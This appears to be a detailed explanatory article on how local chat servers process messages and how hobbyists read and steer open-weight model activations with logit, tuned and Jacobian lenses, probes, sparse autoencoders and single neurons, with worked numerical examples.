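# Reading and steering the activations of open-weight language models on local chat servers

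## What happens inside a local server when it answers a chat message?

An open-weight language model is one whose parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Running one at home gives the user access to its activations, which are the numbers the model computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word) of the text. Commercial chat services don't give users this access. Reading activations means copying them while the model runs and translating them into something a person can interpret, such as a ranked list of words. Intervening means changing them while the model runs so that it gives a different answer. Researchers have done both for years, and in 2026 people outside laboratories started doing so too, during ordinary conversations with models on their own machines.

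Following one message from the keyboard to the answer is enough to show where a tool could attach. Suppose the message is "Describe a rainy morning in one sentence."

### From the chat window to one sequence of tokens

The user types and reads in a chat front-end, while a separate program, the inference server, holds the model in memory and computes the answer. The developers of SillyTavern, a front-end used by hobbyists, describe it as "only an interface" that needs a separate backend for inference. Common backends are vLLM, which suits graphics cards and many simultaneous users, and llama.cpp, whose server program, llama-server, also runs on ordinary processors. Most such servers accept the request format that OpenAI designed for its own service, so front-ends and servers are interchangeable. For instance, Open WebUI's *Starting with OpenAI-Compatible Servers* says that the Open WebUI front-end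 connects to any server that implements the format, local or remote.

When the user presses Enter, the front-end sends the server an HTTP request, the kind of message a browser sends when it submits a form. Nous Research's *Open WebUI Integration* diagrams the exchange as a POST request to the route `/v1/chat/completions` and a stream of text coming back. If the front-end and server run on the same machine, the request goes to "localhost" and never leaves the computer. The body of the request is structured text in JSON format that names the model, sets options such as the temperature (how random the choice of words is), and lists the messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and content. The front-end sends the whole conversation again at every turn because, in this format, the server keeps no record of earlier turns.

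Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that every causal language model (one that predicts text from left to right) continues a sequence of tokens, whether or not it was trained for chat. The server therefore combines the list of chat messages into one text using a chat template, a small script that comes with the model. The template puts markers around each message to show who wrote it, then ends the text with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so that the most likely continuation is a reply. Markers differ between model families, and Hugging Face warns that a chat model performs drastically worse with the wrong ones.

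A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens and replaces each with an integer. In short conversations, many of these tokens come from the template. In an example from OpenVINO's *OpenAI API chat/completions endpoint*, the documentation of Intel's inference software, a one-sentence system message and the user message "hello" total six words, but the server counts 22 prompt tokens, mostly because of the markers the template adds. Each marker has its own activations, so a tool that displays a readout for every position will include tokens the user never typed. To check what text the model received, users can call llama.cpp's `/apply-template` route, which returns the finished string without running the model, or use an option described in vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server* that returns the string along with the answer.

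### One token's path through the layers

The example here is Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. The model card that Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published in August 2026 lists 64 layers, a vector length of 5,120 and a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, a number rounded up with unused entries to suit the hardware.

Write h for the vector that the model keeps for one token. At the start h is the token's entry in a lookup table, 5,120 numbers that depend on nothing but the token. Each layer then makes two additions to it:

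h ← h + Attention(Norm(h))

h ← h + FeedForward(Norm(h))

Attention passes information between tokens. In its ordinary form, the model computes a query from the current token, and a key and a value from the current token and each earlier one. It scores every key against the query and returns a mixture of the values, weighted by the scores. The vector at "morning" starts out the same in every conversation, but after attention it can also encode that this morning is rainy. The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It widens the vector to 17,408 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and narrows the result back to 5,120.

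Since layers only ever add to h, researchers call the running total the residual stream. Its size tends to grow as the additions pile up, and normalisation keeps the inputs to each block on a common scale. ApX's *Qwen 3.8 27B* gives the type as RMS normalisation, which divides a vector by the root of its mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant:

Norm(h) = g · h / √(mean of h²)

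Only the copy that enters a block goes through this step. The stream itself carries on at its own size.

After layer 64 the model normalises h one last time and multiplies it by the unembedding U, a matrix with one row of 5,120 numbers for each vocabulary token, or about 1.27 billion numbers in all:

z = U · Norm(h)

The result z holds a score for every token in the vocabulary. To turn scores into probabilities, the server divides them by the temperature T, exponentiates them and rescales them to sum to one: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

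The final h is the starting vector plus 128 additions, two for each layer. Because matrix multiplication distributes over a sum, the tutorial chapter *The Residual Stream* can split each token's score into contributions from the starting vector, the attention heads and the feed-forward blocks. The split is exact only if the divisor in the last normalisation is held fixed, since that divisor depends on the whole sum. The additive design also explains why so many tools work on h. The vector has the same number of entries at every layer, later blocks can use whatever earlier ones added, and anything an outsider adds passes through the later layers in the same way as the model's own additions.

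### Prompt processing, generation and the KV cache

The server first processes the whole prompt. Since all the prompt's tokens are already available, it can run them through the layers together, in batches of up to 512 tokens by llama.cpp's default. This produces vectors at each of the 64 layers for every prompt token, but the server needs only the scores at the last position to start the answer.

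The server then picks a token. For this model's default mode, Qwen recommends a temperature of 1.0 and a restriction to at most the 20 most likely tokens, from which the server draws one at random according to their probabilities. If it draws "Rain", it appends that token to the sequence, runs it alone through all 64 layers, gets a new set of scores and draws again. The loop ends when the server draws a special end token or the answer reaches a length limit. By default, Qwen3.8 writes a passage of "thinking" before its answer, and the same loop produces that passage. Because the draws are random, two runs of the same question can produce different sentences even when their prompt activations are practically the same.

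Each new token's attention needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. The server stores these in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. The cached entries stay valid because later tokens can't affect earlier ones in a causal model, so the keys and values for "rainy" are the same however the answer continues. The server can also reuse the cache between turns. By default, llama.cpp compares each new prompt with the previous one and processes only the part after their common beginning. A user who starts copying activations at the third turn of a conversation may therefore get them only for the newest message. The llama.cpp documentation also warns that reusing the cache can make results vary slightly from run to run, because the arithmetic is not guaranteed to be bit-for-bit identical across batch sizes.

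Qwen3.8-27B has a smaller cache because only 16 of its 64 layers use ordinary attention. The other 48 use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that compresses earlier tokens into a state of fixed size. Each ordinary layer stores 4 keys and 4 values per token, each 256 numbers long, which makes 32,768 numbers per token across the 16 layers.

### What comes back and what the server discards

If streaming is on, the server sends each token to the front-end as soon as the model generates it, so the sentence about the rain appears piece by piece in the chat window. Otherwise, the front-end waits for a single JSON object. In OpenVINO's example, this object contains the reply text, the reason generation stopped, the token counts, and a `logprobs` field set to null.

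That empty field is usually the closest an ordinary chat request gets to the model's internals. A client that asks for log-probabilities gets, for each position in the answer, the probability of the chosen token and of the most likely alternatives, which might show that "Grey" was almost as likely as "Rain". vLLM also documents request options for the probabilities of the prompt's tokens, the token numbers, and, for models that divide their layers into "experts", data on which experts handled which token, but not for activations. Token probabilities are computed at the very end, after the unembedding, so they don't directly show the value of h at layer 20 or layer 40.

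The server computes all of that but discards it, because ordinary text generation doesn't use it again. Once a layer has updated h, the server can reuse the memory that held the old value. Keeping one vector after each of the 64 layers would mean storing 327,680 numbers per token, ten times as many as Qwen3.8-27B stores in its KV cache. At two bytes per number, a conversation that filled the model's native context of 262,144 tokens would need about 17 gigabytes for the cache and about 172 gigabytes for a full record of the residual stream.

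Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, describe the same conflict from the engineer's side. Inference servers budget graphics memory tightly and reuse it heavily. A naive copying routine keeps data in memory for longer, competes with the KV cache for space and breaks optimisations that assume a fixed sequence of operations. They argue that live access to internal states is rare, despite plentiful demand, because nobody designed the infrastructure for it. They have built software to fill this gap, so they have some stake in the claim, and the demand they document comes mostly from research and from companies that monitor or speed up their models. But their technical point holds, since Hugging Face's generation tools can already return a model's hidden states, the usual programming name for vectors like h, and the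 chat route has no field for them. Only the company can change that on a closed service, whereas the user of a local server can modify the program and controls the memory that the activations pass through.

### How the practice spread in 2026

For a long time that freedom was of little use to most people, because the models they could run at home were weak. In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*, a blog post of May 2026, the software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that steering (adding a chosen direction to the activations to push the output towards some behaviour) had stayed a curiosity partly because, until very recently, no open model was strong enough to be worth the trouble. He also argues that large laboratories had little use for steering, since they can train a model to behave as they like, and that customers who use a model through an API cannot access its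 activations.

The hardware evidence broadly supports him. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the most capable open models, most of them too large for such a card, lagged behind the best models by an average of four months. Qwen3.8-27B needs about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, but only about 14 gigabytes plus working memory at four bits per parameter, a common compression for home use. Qwen reports that it scored 61.7 on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, against 53.4 for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The two scores come from different set-ups, and Epoch AI cautions that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may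 be longer than the scores suggest.

DwarfStar 4 prompted Goedecke to write. It was a program derived from llama.cpp that ran a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and had steering built in. Its author, antirez, reported that 96 or 128 gigabytes of memory were enough to run it. That much memory requires a high-end Mac or a similarly expensive machine. He also wrote that this was the first local model he had used for serious work he would normally have given to Claude or GPT.

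Goedecke doubted that much would come of steering. He pointed out that a prompt also changes a model's activations, and with finer control, so he saw little point in steering a model towards long answers when one can ask for them. After antirez and other readers objected, he added that steering can change some trained-in behaviour that prompting cannot. He expected any practical use to emerge within about six months.

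In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool that turns an intermediate activation into a ranked list of words. A lens has to be fitted to each model separately, but Anthropic released the code for doing so, and people could download lenses that others had already fitted. That same month a collection named *jspace lenses* offered lenses for five open-weight models, including versions of Google's Gemma. By August *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* covered eight, including Qwen3.6-27B, the predecessor of the model described above. *jspace-lenses*, a separate collection despite the similar name, includes a lens for a small DeepSeek coding model of 1.3 billion parameters that was fitted overnight on an Apple M4 laptop, using 40 passages of text at about nine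 minutes each.

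## How does a lens turn an activation into words?

The lens files that people shared in the summer of 2026 hold one large matrix for each layer of a model. The easiest way to see what those matrices correct is to look at an older lens, which needs no file.

### The logit lens

Every model already contains a way to turn a vector into words: its last two steps, the final normalisation and the unembedding U. The logit lens applies those steps early. ("Logit" is the usual name for a token's score before the server converts scores into probabilities.) If h(l) is the residual vector that leaves layer l, the lens computes

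scores = U · Norm(h(l))

and sorts the vocabulary by score. The model's real final vector is h(l) plus everything the later layers add, so the logit lens shows which token the model would favour if all those layers added nothing.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) credits the logit lens to the blogger nostalgebraist, who tried it on GPT-2 in 2020 and found that its guesses moved fairly steadily towards the model's final answer from layer to layer. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, gives an example from Gemma-3-4b, a small Google model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", which requires the model to infer that the animal is a spider. In the earlier layers shown, the logit lens listed fillers such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight"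 appeared at layer 29.

The logit lens often produces gibberish in earlier layers because training optimizes only the model's final scores. Layer 20 can store "rain" along a different direction from the one U scores as "rain", as long as later layers convert it. Applying U at layer 20 then gives high scores to whatever tokens lie near that other direction. The lens works in late layers because each layer adds to h instead of replacing it, so by then most of the vector is already in its final form.

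Belrose and colleagues measured this drift. They found that the farther apart two layers were, the less their vectors' patterns of variation resembled each other, and a few coordinates with very large values added to the difference. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, two open models, the lens's top word was often the input token in more than half the layers. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured certain tokens, compared with the model's own output, until the very end of the network.

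### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy was to train a correction for each layer:

scores = U · Norm(A · h(l) + b)

Here A is a square matrix that changes the coordinates, and b is a constant vector that stands in for what the later layers add on average. Training kept the model fixed and adjusted A and b to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's own final probabilities. The mismatch was measured by KL divergence, Σ p · log(p/q), where p is the model's probability for a token and q is the lens's. It is zero when the two agree on every token. A started as the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, so training began from the logit lens. Training took 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens in all.

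The tuned lens predicted the model's output much better than the logit lens did. A tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, as one trained on Vicuna itself. This is useful for people who run fine-tuned models at home, because there may be no lens for their particular version.

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's answer, so it shows that answer as soon as anything in the vector allows a guess. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the lenses on a prompt whose answer, "red", depends on first working out "Mars". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38 per cent of the way through the model, with "Mars" lower down the list. In the first third of the model, its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from b, which is the same whatever the text. The tuned lens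 is useful for predicting the next token early, but less so for seeing the steps that lead to it.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues measured how the model's later layers carry a change forward, instead of training a correction. A very small change to one coordinate of h(l, t), the vector that leaves layer l at position t, can change the final vector h(final, t′) at the same position or a later one. The Jacobian is the table of all these effects. The entry in row i and column j is the change in coordinate i of the final vector per unit of change in coordinate j of the earlier one. For Qwen3.8-27B the table is 5,120 by 5,120.

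The lens uses an average of many such tables:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

The average runs over a set of text passages, over the source positions t within each passage, and over the target positions t′ from t onwards. The readout is then

scores = U · Norm(J(l) · h(l))

so a single matrix replaces all the layers after l, and the model's usual last two steps do the rest. If J(l) is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

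The list includes words the model may produce later, as well as candidates for the next token, because the target positions include later positions as well as the current one. In the prompt "Describe a rainy morning in one sentence.", the final vector at "rainy" predicts the next token, "morning". Attention at later positions also draws on "rainy", so a small change there shifts later final vectors too, including those from which the model writes its answer. A direction at "rainy" that makes "umbrella" more likely twenty tokens later therefore counts towards J(l), even if it has no effect on the next token. Gurnee and colleagues used passages of 128 tokens, so their lenses cover effects at most 127 tokens later, a much shorter span than many chat conversations.

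The Jacobian of one passage reflects both what an activation generally tends to make the model say and its particular effect in that passage. For example, "rain" might lead to a cancelled picnic in one text and a good harvest in another. Averaging over a thousand unrelated texts largely removes these particular effects and leaves those that hold in most contexts, such as making the model more likely to say "rain" itself. The lens therefore lists words that the model is disposed to say, even if it never says them.

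### A worked example with two numbers

Suppose a model keeps only two numbers per token and has a vocabulary of three tokens. The rows of U are (1, 0) for "rain", (0, 1) for "sun" and (−1, −1) for "wind". We leave out the learned constants, so Norm divides a vector by the root of its mean square. The vector at some middle layer is h = (1, 3).

For the logit lens, the divisor is √((1 + 9)/2) = 2.24, and the normalised vector is (0.45, 1.34). The scores are 0.45 for "rain", 1.34 for "sun" and −1.79 for "wind". These scores convert to probabilities of 69 per cent for "sun" and 28 per cent for "rain".

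Now suppose that this model's middle layers use the second coordinate to store "rain". The later layers add part of it to the first coordinate and remove most of it from the second, by amounts that depend on the text. Two passages are enough for a toy fit:

| | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian, passage 1 | 1, 1.5 | 0, 0.1 |
| Jacobian, passage 2 | 1, 0.5 | 0, 0.3 |
| Average J | 1, 1.0 | 0, 0.2 |

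Multiplying gives J · h = (1 + 3, 0.6) = (4, 0.6). The divisor is now 2.86 and the normalised vector is (1.40, 0.21), so the scores are 1.40 for "rain", 0.21 for "sun" and −1.61 for "wind". These scores give "rain" a probability of 74 per cent.

Whether "rain" is right depends on what the later layers do in this conversation. If they move 80% of the second coordinate to the first, the true final vector is (3.4, 0.6) and the model favours "rain". The J-lens then has the right word, although its vector is slightly off. But if the later layers had left the second coordinate alone, the model would have favoured "sun" and the J-lens would still have listed "rain", because J is the same for every conversation.

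The same score can be calculated in a different order. Multiplying the "rain" row of U by J gives (1, 1). The inner product of that vector with h is 4, and dividing by 2.86 gives 1.40 again. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes the J-lens in this form, which shows that each vocabulary token has its own direction at each layer. A program that monitors only "rain" needs only the "rain" direction. Interventions such as swapping one concept for another can use the same directions.

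### Fitting a lens

Fitting means computing J(l) for every layer. Software for training neural networks already has the necessary routine, the backward pass, which takes one number that the model has computed and finds its derivative with respect to every earlier value. Anthropic's published code, *jacobian-lens*, uses it roughly as follows:

1. Run a passage through the model and keep the residual vectors at every layer and position.
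2. Pick one coordinate of the final vector, add up its values at all positions, and run a backward pass from that sum. The derivative at position t then covers only t and later positions, because a token can't affect earlier ones.
3. Average these derivatives over the source positions. The result is one row of the passage's matrix, for every layer at once.
4. Do the same for every other coordinate and every other passage, then average the passages' matrices.

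Step 2 sums the effects on the target positions, while the formula averages them. For passages of equal length, this changes J(l) only by a constant factor, which the final normalisation cancels, so the word lists are the same.

The fit needs one backward pass per coordinate. For Qwen3.8-27B that is 5,120 per passage, or 5.12 million for the 1,000 passages that Gurnee and colleagues used, though programs save time by computing many coordinates in one batch. Those passages total only 128,000 tokens, about a five-hundredth of what the tuned lens used. A home user can use far fewer passages. Anthropic advises alongside its code that about 100 are enough for a usable lens, and Gurnee and colleagues saw only modest gains beyond 10. The lenses in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* used 25.

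At that scale, a laptop can do the job if the model is small. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, reports about 11 hours for Qwen3.5-0.8B with 100 passages. The overnight fit of the small DeepSeek model works out at about six hours. One hobbyist reported that 256,000 backward passes took a few hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics card. That many would cover 50 passages at Qwen3.8-27B's width. The largest published example is probably *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, for a model of about 950 billion parameters. It used 250 passages and took 18.6 hours on two machines with eight H200 cards each, or about 300 card-hours.

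Mistakes in fitting a lens can be hard to notice. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* describes four wrong attempts, all of which gave plausible numbers. One mistake was to copy the vector that enters a layer instead of the one that leaves it. The resulting lens had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a published one (1 means the same direction), and the difference was small enough to pass for noise. Correcting all the mistakes raised the similarity to 0.998.

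The formula doesn't show some of the conventions behind such mistakes. Gurnee and colleagues usually stop at the second-to-last layer because the last one sometimes adds noisy words to the lists. People fitting a lens also drop the first few positions of each passage, where activations can be unusual, and the final position, which has no next token. The Olmo fit drops the first 4 positions, while Fireworks AI's *J Lens Kimi K3 Qwen* drops the first 16, which leaves 22 usable positions in a 39-token passage once the final one is also dropped.

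A lens's readout also depends on the text used to fit it. *Sparse Readout Prism* reports that lenses fitted on English and on Chinese passages produce words in different languages from the same activation. Chinese words in the readout of an English conversation therefore aren't enough to show that the model is "thinking in Chinese".

### Ready-made files and the cost of a readout

Most users will download a lens. Each file in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* holds the stack of matrices and records the model, the number of passages, the text collection and the target layer. This record is worth checking because the software may not catch a mismatch. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B have the same number of layers and the same vector length, so a lens for one will fit the other and produce word lists that may be meaningless. The artifact collection's loading example also turns off PyTorch's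 protection against files that contain executable code. A user should do this only with files from people they trust.

The lens adds one matrix product, J(l) · h(l), for each layer it reads. For Qwen3.8-27B, that product takes about 26 million multiplications per token, compared with roughly 27 billion for the model's own computation. The unembedding that follows takes about 1.27 billion per layer. Reading the whole vocabulary at five layers therefore adds about a quarter to the computation for each token, and reading it at all 64 layers makes the total roughly four times as large. The matrices for the whole model also take up more than 3 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per number.

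A short watch list takes far less computation. For a thousand weather words, a program can compute the directions in advance, after which each word takes 5,120 multiplications per layer. Reading five layers then adds about a tenth of one per cent to the computation. If the program also skips the division by the size of J(l) · h(l), it still ranks the watched words correctly at any one position, but their scores are no longer comparable between positions. If it converts the scores into probabilities within the watch list, they will add up to 100 per cent even when the conversation has nothing to do with weather.

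### Reading a grid of layers and positions

Lens programs usually show a grid with one column for each token of the text and one row for each layer. Each cell contains the top word of the readout for that token and layer. In the display included with Anthropic's code, the bottom row is the model's actual output, and clicking a cell "pins" its word so the user can follow that word's rank through all the other cells. Other displays put the deepest layer at the top, so users may need to check which way up the grid is.

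A column depends only on the text up to and including its own token. If "rain" appears in the column for "morning", the model computed it without using any later text. The columns for the chat template's markers can also be informative.

The readout in a single column changes from the first layer to the last. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the column for "ook", a piece of "crookedly", the lists at some intermediate layers included "fruit", "thoughts" and "imagine". "Orange" was at the top over a range of layers, although it appeared in neither the instruction nor the copied sentence. In the last few layers, the list switched to "edly", the token the model was about to write.

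The same sequence appeared widely in their experiments. The readout was mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, then showed concepts in the middle layers and the next token in the last few. In a 64-layer model, the noise would end at about layer 21, but the borders vary between models. In the spider example, "spiders" first appeared in the J-lens readout at layer 21 of 34, ranked first in layers 22 to 24, and was replaced by "legs" and "claws" at layer 25. Gurnee and colleagues call the middle band a workspace, after a theory of consciousness, but reading the grid doesn't depend on that comparison. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* also finds the lens informative whether or not the analogy holds.

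A word in the middle band may not be the model's answer or even lead to it. The Qwen3.5-0.8B tutorial uses the French prompt "La saison après l'été est l'" (the season after summer is). With the J-lens, the English word "season" first entered the top ten at layer 16 and reached rank 2, while "autumn" reached rank 9. With the logit lens, "season" stayed below rank 999 at the same depths. Although the J-lens grid showed a relevant concept, the model's most likely next word was wrong: "année" (year) had 67 per cent and "automne" (autumn) only 2 per cent.

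Every cell has a top word, even when the activation contains nothing that a word could express, so one odd entry is weak evidence. A related word that persists over several neighbouring layers is better evidence. Pinning follows one exact token, so pinning " season" with a leading space misses "season" without one, which is a different token with its own rank. A list also doesn't show how its words relate to each other. "Rain", "Monday" and "picnic" might come from a picnic that rain spoiled on Monday or from one moved to Monday to avoid the rain.

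### Variants

Several variants of the J-lens count different effects of h(l). Gurnee and colleagues tried a self-only version, which keeps only the effect on the token's own position and so is closer to the logit lens, and a future-only version, which keeps only the effects on later tokens. Another version holds the attention weights fixed, so that a change in h(l) can alter the information attention carries forward but not how strongly each position attends to the others. The results were similar enough that a home user has little reason to prefer one of these over the standard lens.

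The R-lens makes a bigger difference. *R-lens: making J-lens more faithful on early layers* starts from the suspicion that the noise in early layers comes partly from the J-lens itself, because the backward pass has to cross almost the whole model and errors build up on the way. The R-lens keeps the same averaging but changes the backward pass at three points where the model isn't linear, using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for tracing an output back to its inputs:

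- In the normalisation steps, it treats the divisor as a constant.
- In the feed-forward block's nonlinear function, z · σ(z), where σ(z) lies between 0 and 1, it treats σ(z) as a constant.
- Where the feed-forward block multiplies two numbers a and b, it halves the derivative for each. With ordinary derivatives, a and b would each get credit for the whole product, 2ab in total, and halving brings this back to ab.

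The model's answers stay exactly the same, and the fit takes hardly any more compute. On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" from layer 2, while the J-lens showed it only from layer 14. The R-lens also showed far fewer meaningless tokens in the early layers. So an early layer may hold something readable even if its row in a J-lens grid is noisy.

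The gain grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models of each type that the R-lens's developers tested. The J-lens may also work poorly on small models, since *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* found it worse than the plain logit lens. The R-lens is also harder to interpret than the J-lens because its matrix is no longer an average derivative. A high rank for "Japan" therefore no longer means, by definition, that a small push in that direction makes "Japan" more likely.

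None of these lenses can show a concept that takes several tokens. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, the closest the J-lens came to "photosynthesis" was the fragment "phot". Their template lens gets around this by starting from a fixed list of words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that stop just before the word would naturally appear. The researchers averaged the model's activations at those stopping points, subtracted the average for all other words, and corrected for directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. This gives a direction for the whole word and takes a few hundred forward passes per word. A ready-made version for Qwen3.6-27B has 13,174 entries, including "ice cream" and "New Zealand", and cannot show a word or phrase outside that list. Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the answer in early layers and misses the steps in between.

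## What do probes, sparse autoencoders and verbalizers show that a lens does not?

A J-lens lists words that the model is disposed to say. A model can write formally without being disposed to say "formal", so a user who wants to know whether the replies have become more formal during a conversation may find no sign of it in the grid. Three other kinds of tool can detect such a property. A probe scores one property that the user chose beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) lists active "features" from a dictionary of thousands, and a verbalizer describes the activation in sentences.

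### Probes

The simplest probe needs two piles of text, say 72 formal replies and 72 casual ones. The user runs them all through the model, copies the residual vectors at one layer, averages each pile and subtracts:

w = (mean of h over the formal replies) − (mean of h over the casual replies)

The inner product w · h then scores any new token, and a higher score means more formal. This method is called difference of means. Logistic regression starts from the same two piles but fits w, together with a constant b, so that

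p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

comes as close as possible to 1 on formal tokens and 0 on casual ones. Difference of means picks up everything that differs on average between the piles, including accidents, such as the formal replies being mostly about business. Logistic regression can give less weight to coordinates that vary a lot within each pile, but it will exploit any accident that helps to tell the piles apart.

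A live trait monitor scores each token as the model generates it. The plain inner product is awkward for this, because a long vector gets a large score whatever it encodes. All activations at a layer also tend to share a large common part, which has nothing to do with formality. The monitor therefore subtracts an average activation μ and takes the cosine of the angle to w:

score = (h − μ) · w / (|h − μ| · |w|)

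In a model with two numbers per token, where w = (0, 1) and μ = (10, 1), the activations (11, 3) and (11, 0) have similar cosines with w before centring, 0.26 and 0.00. Centring subtracts μ, which gives (1, 2) and (1, −1), and the cosines become 0.89 and −0.71.

Real scores are far smaller. The cosine between two random directions in 5,120 dimensions is typically about ±0.014, so a score of 0.1 may be meaningful. But activations aren't random, so the only way to learn what counts as a high score is to run the monitor on ordinary replies first. The average μ should also come from text similar to the chats being monitored. If it comes from encyclopaedia articles, h − μ will also include the general differences between chats and encyclopaedia articles.

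*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of detection methods. It tested them on 500 concepts in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, at two layers each. For each concept a GPT model wrote 72 training texts that contained it, and Gemma wrote 72 that didn't. The test texts included hard cases that used a related word in a different sense. The metric was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it (guessing gives 0.5). Difference of means averaged 0.942 and logistic regression 0.940, a gap too small to matter.

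For comparison, asking a language model to rate the text scored 0.929, and a classifier that only counted words, with no access to activations, scored 0.914. So when a concept is plain in the text, a probe doesn't add much to reading the text, except that it takes little compute and works while the model is still writing. There is a stronger case for using probes to detect properties that the text doesn't show yet, but AxBench did not test this.

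Rare concepts are harder to detect. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 texts without the concept, so that only about 1 per cent of the texts contained it, and measured F1, a score that falls with both false alarms and misses. The score for difference of means dropped from 0.90–0.93 to 0.71–0.79, depending on the model and layer. A home monitor usually has to detect something similarly rare, since most tokens in most chats are unrelated to the property it monitors.

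The test texts also resemble the training texts, because the same GPT model wrote the positive examples for both. A user's own chats can differ from the training texts in topic, language and length, and a formality probe trained on business letters may detect business topics rather than formality. Testing the probe on about twenty of the user's own messages, labeled by hand, would be a better guide than the benchmark score.

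### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

Unlike a probe, which needs labels for a concept chosen in advance, an SAE is trained without labels and produces a dictionary of directions that someone then has to name. SAEs are used because a model may encode more concepts than it has coordinates, so that each coordinate mixes several of them. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe the aim as disentangling this mixture in a space with many more dimensions.

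The encoder turns h into a long list f of feature strengths, and the decoder adds up one fixed direction per feature to rebuild h:

f = σ(W · h + b)

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

Here σ sets weak or negative values to zero. In the original recipe, training minimises |h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The first term measures reconstruction error, and the second grows with total feature strength, which pushes most features to zero for any given token. A token in the middle of "a rainy morning" might then be encoded as 4.1 of one feature, 2.7 of another and small amounts of a few dozen more.

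Readers can't interpret the numbers until the features have names, and there are too many features for people to name by hand, so a second language model names them. It reads text samples on which a feature is active and writes a short description. It then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other samples, and the correlation between predicted and actual activity is the feature's interpretability score. Ronge and colleagues point out that a label made this way depends only on the texts that activate the feature, so it carries no information about how the feature affects the first model's output.

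One attempt to reproduce Anthropic's published SAE results used open SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Basic feature extraction worked, but some features activated in odd ways, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. The paper's title gives the example of a "coffee" feature that activates on coffins.

AxBench shows roughly how much accuracy is lost by relying on labels, because its 500 concepts were themselves the labels of SAE features. When Wu and colleagues used each feature to detect the concept on its own label, the average AUROC was 0.695. When they ignored the labels and chose whichever feature in the dictionary best separated the 144 training texts, the average rose to 0.917. The gap doesn't measure how many labels are wrong, since a label can be roughly right and its feature still a weak detector. Part of the shortfall on the smaller Gemma may also come from using SAEs made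 for the base model on the chat version. Still, the dictionary evidently often contained a good detector under a different label. A user who wants a "rain" feature would therefore do better to test a handful of candidates on sentences about rain and about dry weather before relying on the one labelled "rain".

An SAE is trained for one layer of one model. Most users will download one, and Neuronpedia, a project that hosts interpretability tools, has helped make them easy to find for Gemma, Llama and recent small Qwen models. At Qwen3.8-27B's width, a dictionary of 16,000 features would take about a third of a gigabyte per layer and add about 0.3 per cent to the computation for each token. A larger dictionary can capture more features but needs more memory and computation. Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, and its makers still thought it was orders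 of magnitude short of complete. At Qwen's width, a dictionary that large would hold some 350 billion numbers, about thirteen times as many as the model itself.

### Single neurons as detectors

In late 2026 several groups argued that the dictionary may be unnecessary. Each of the 17,408 numbers inside a feed-forward block of Qwen3.8-27B is a neuron, which adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. The server already computes all of the model's neurons, about 1.1 million in total.

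Researchers had largely given up on interpreting neurons because a single one often responds to unrelated inputs. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse and easy to summarize in a few words. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide.

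It helps to look at what a neuron adds to the model's activations as well as what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for two inputs with little in common, a program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", but its automatic label, written from the inputs, doesn't mention John. Across the paper's samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer.

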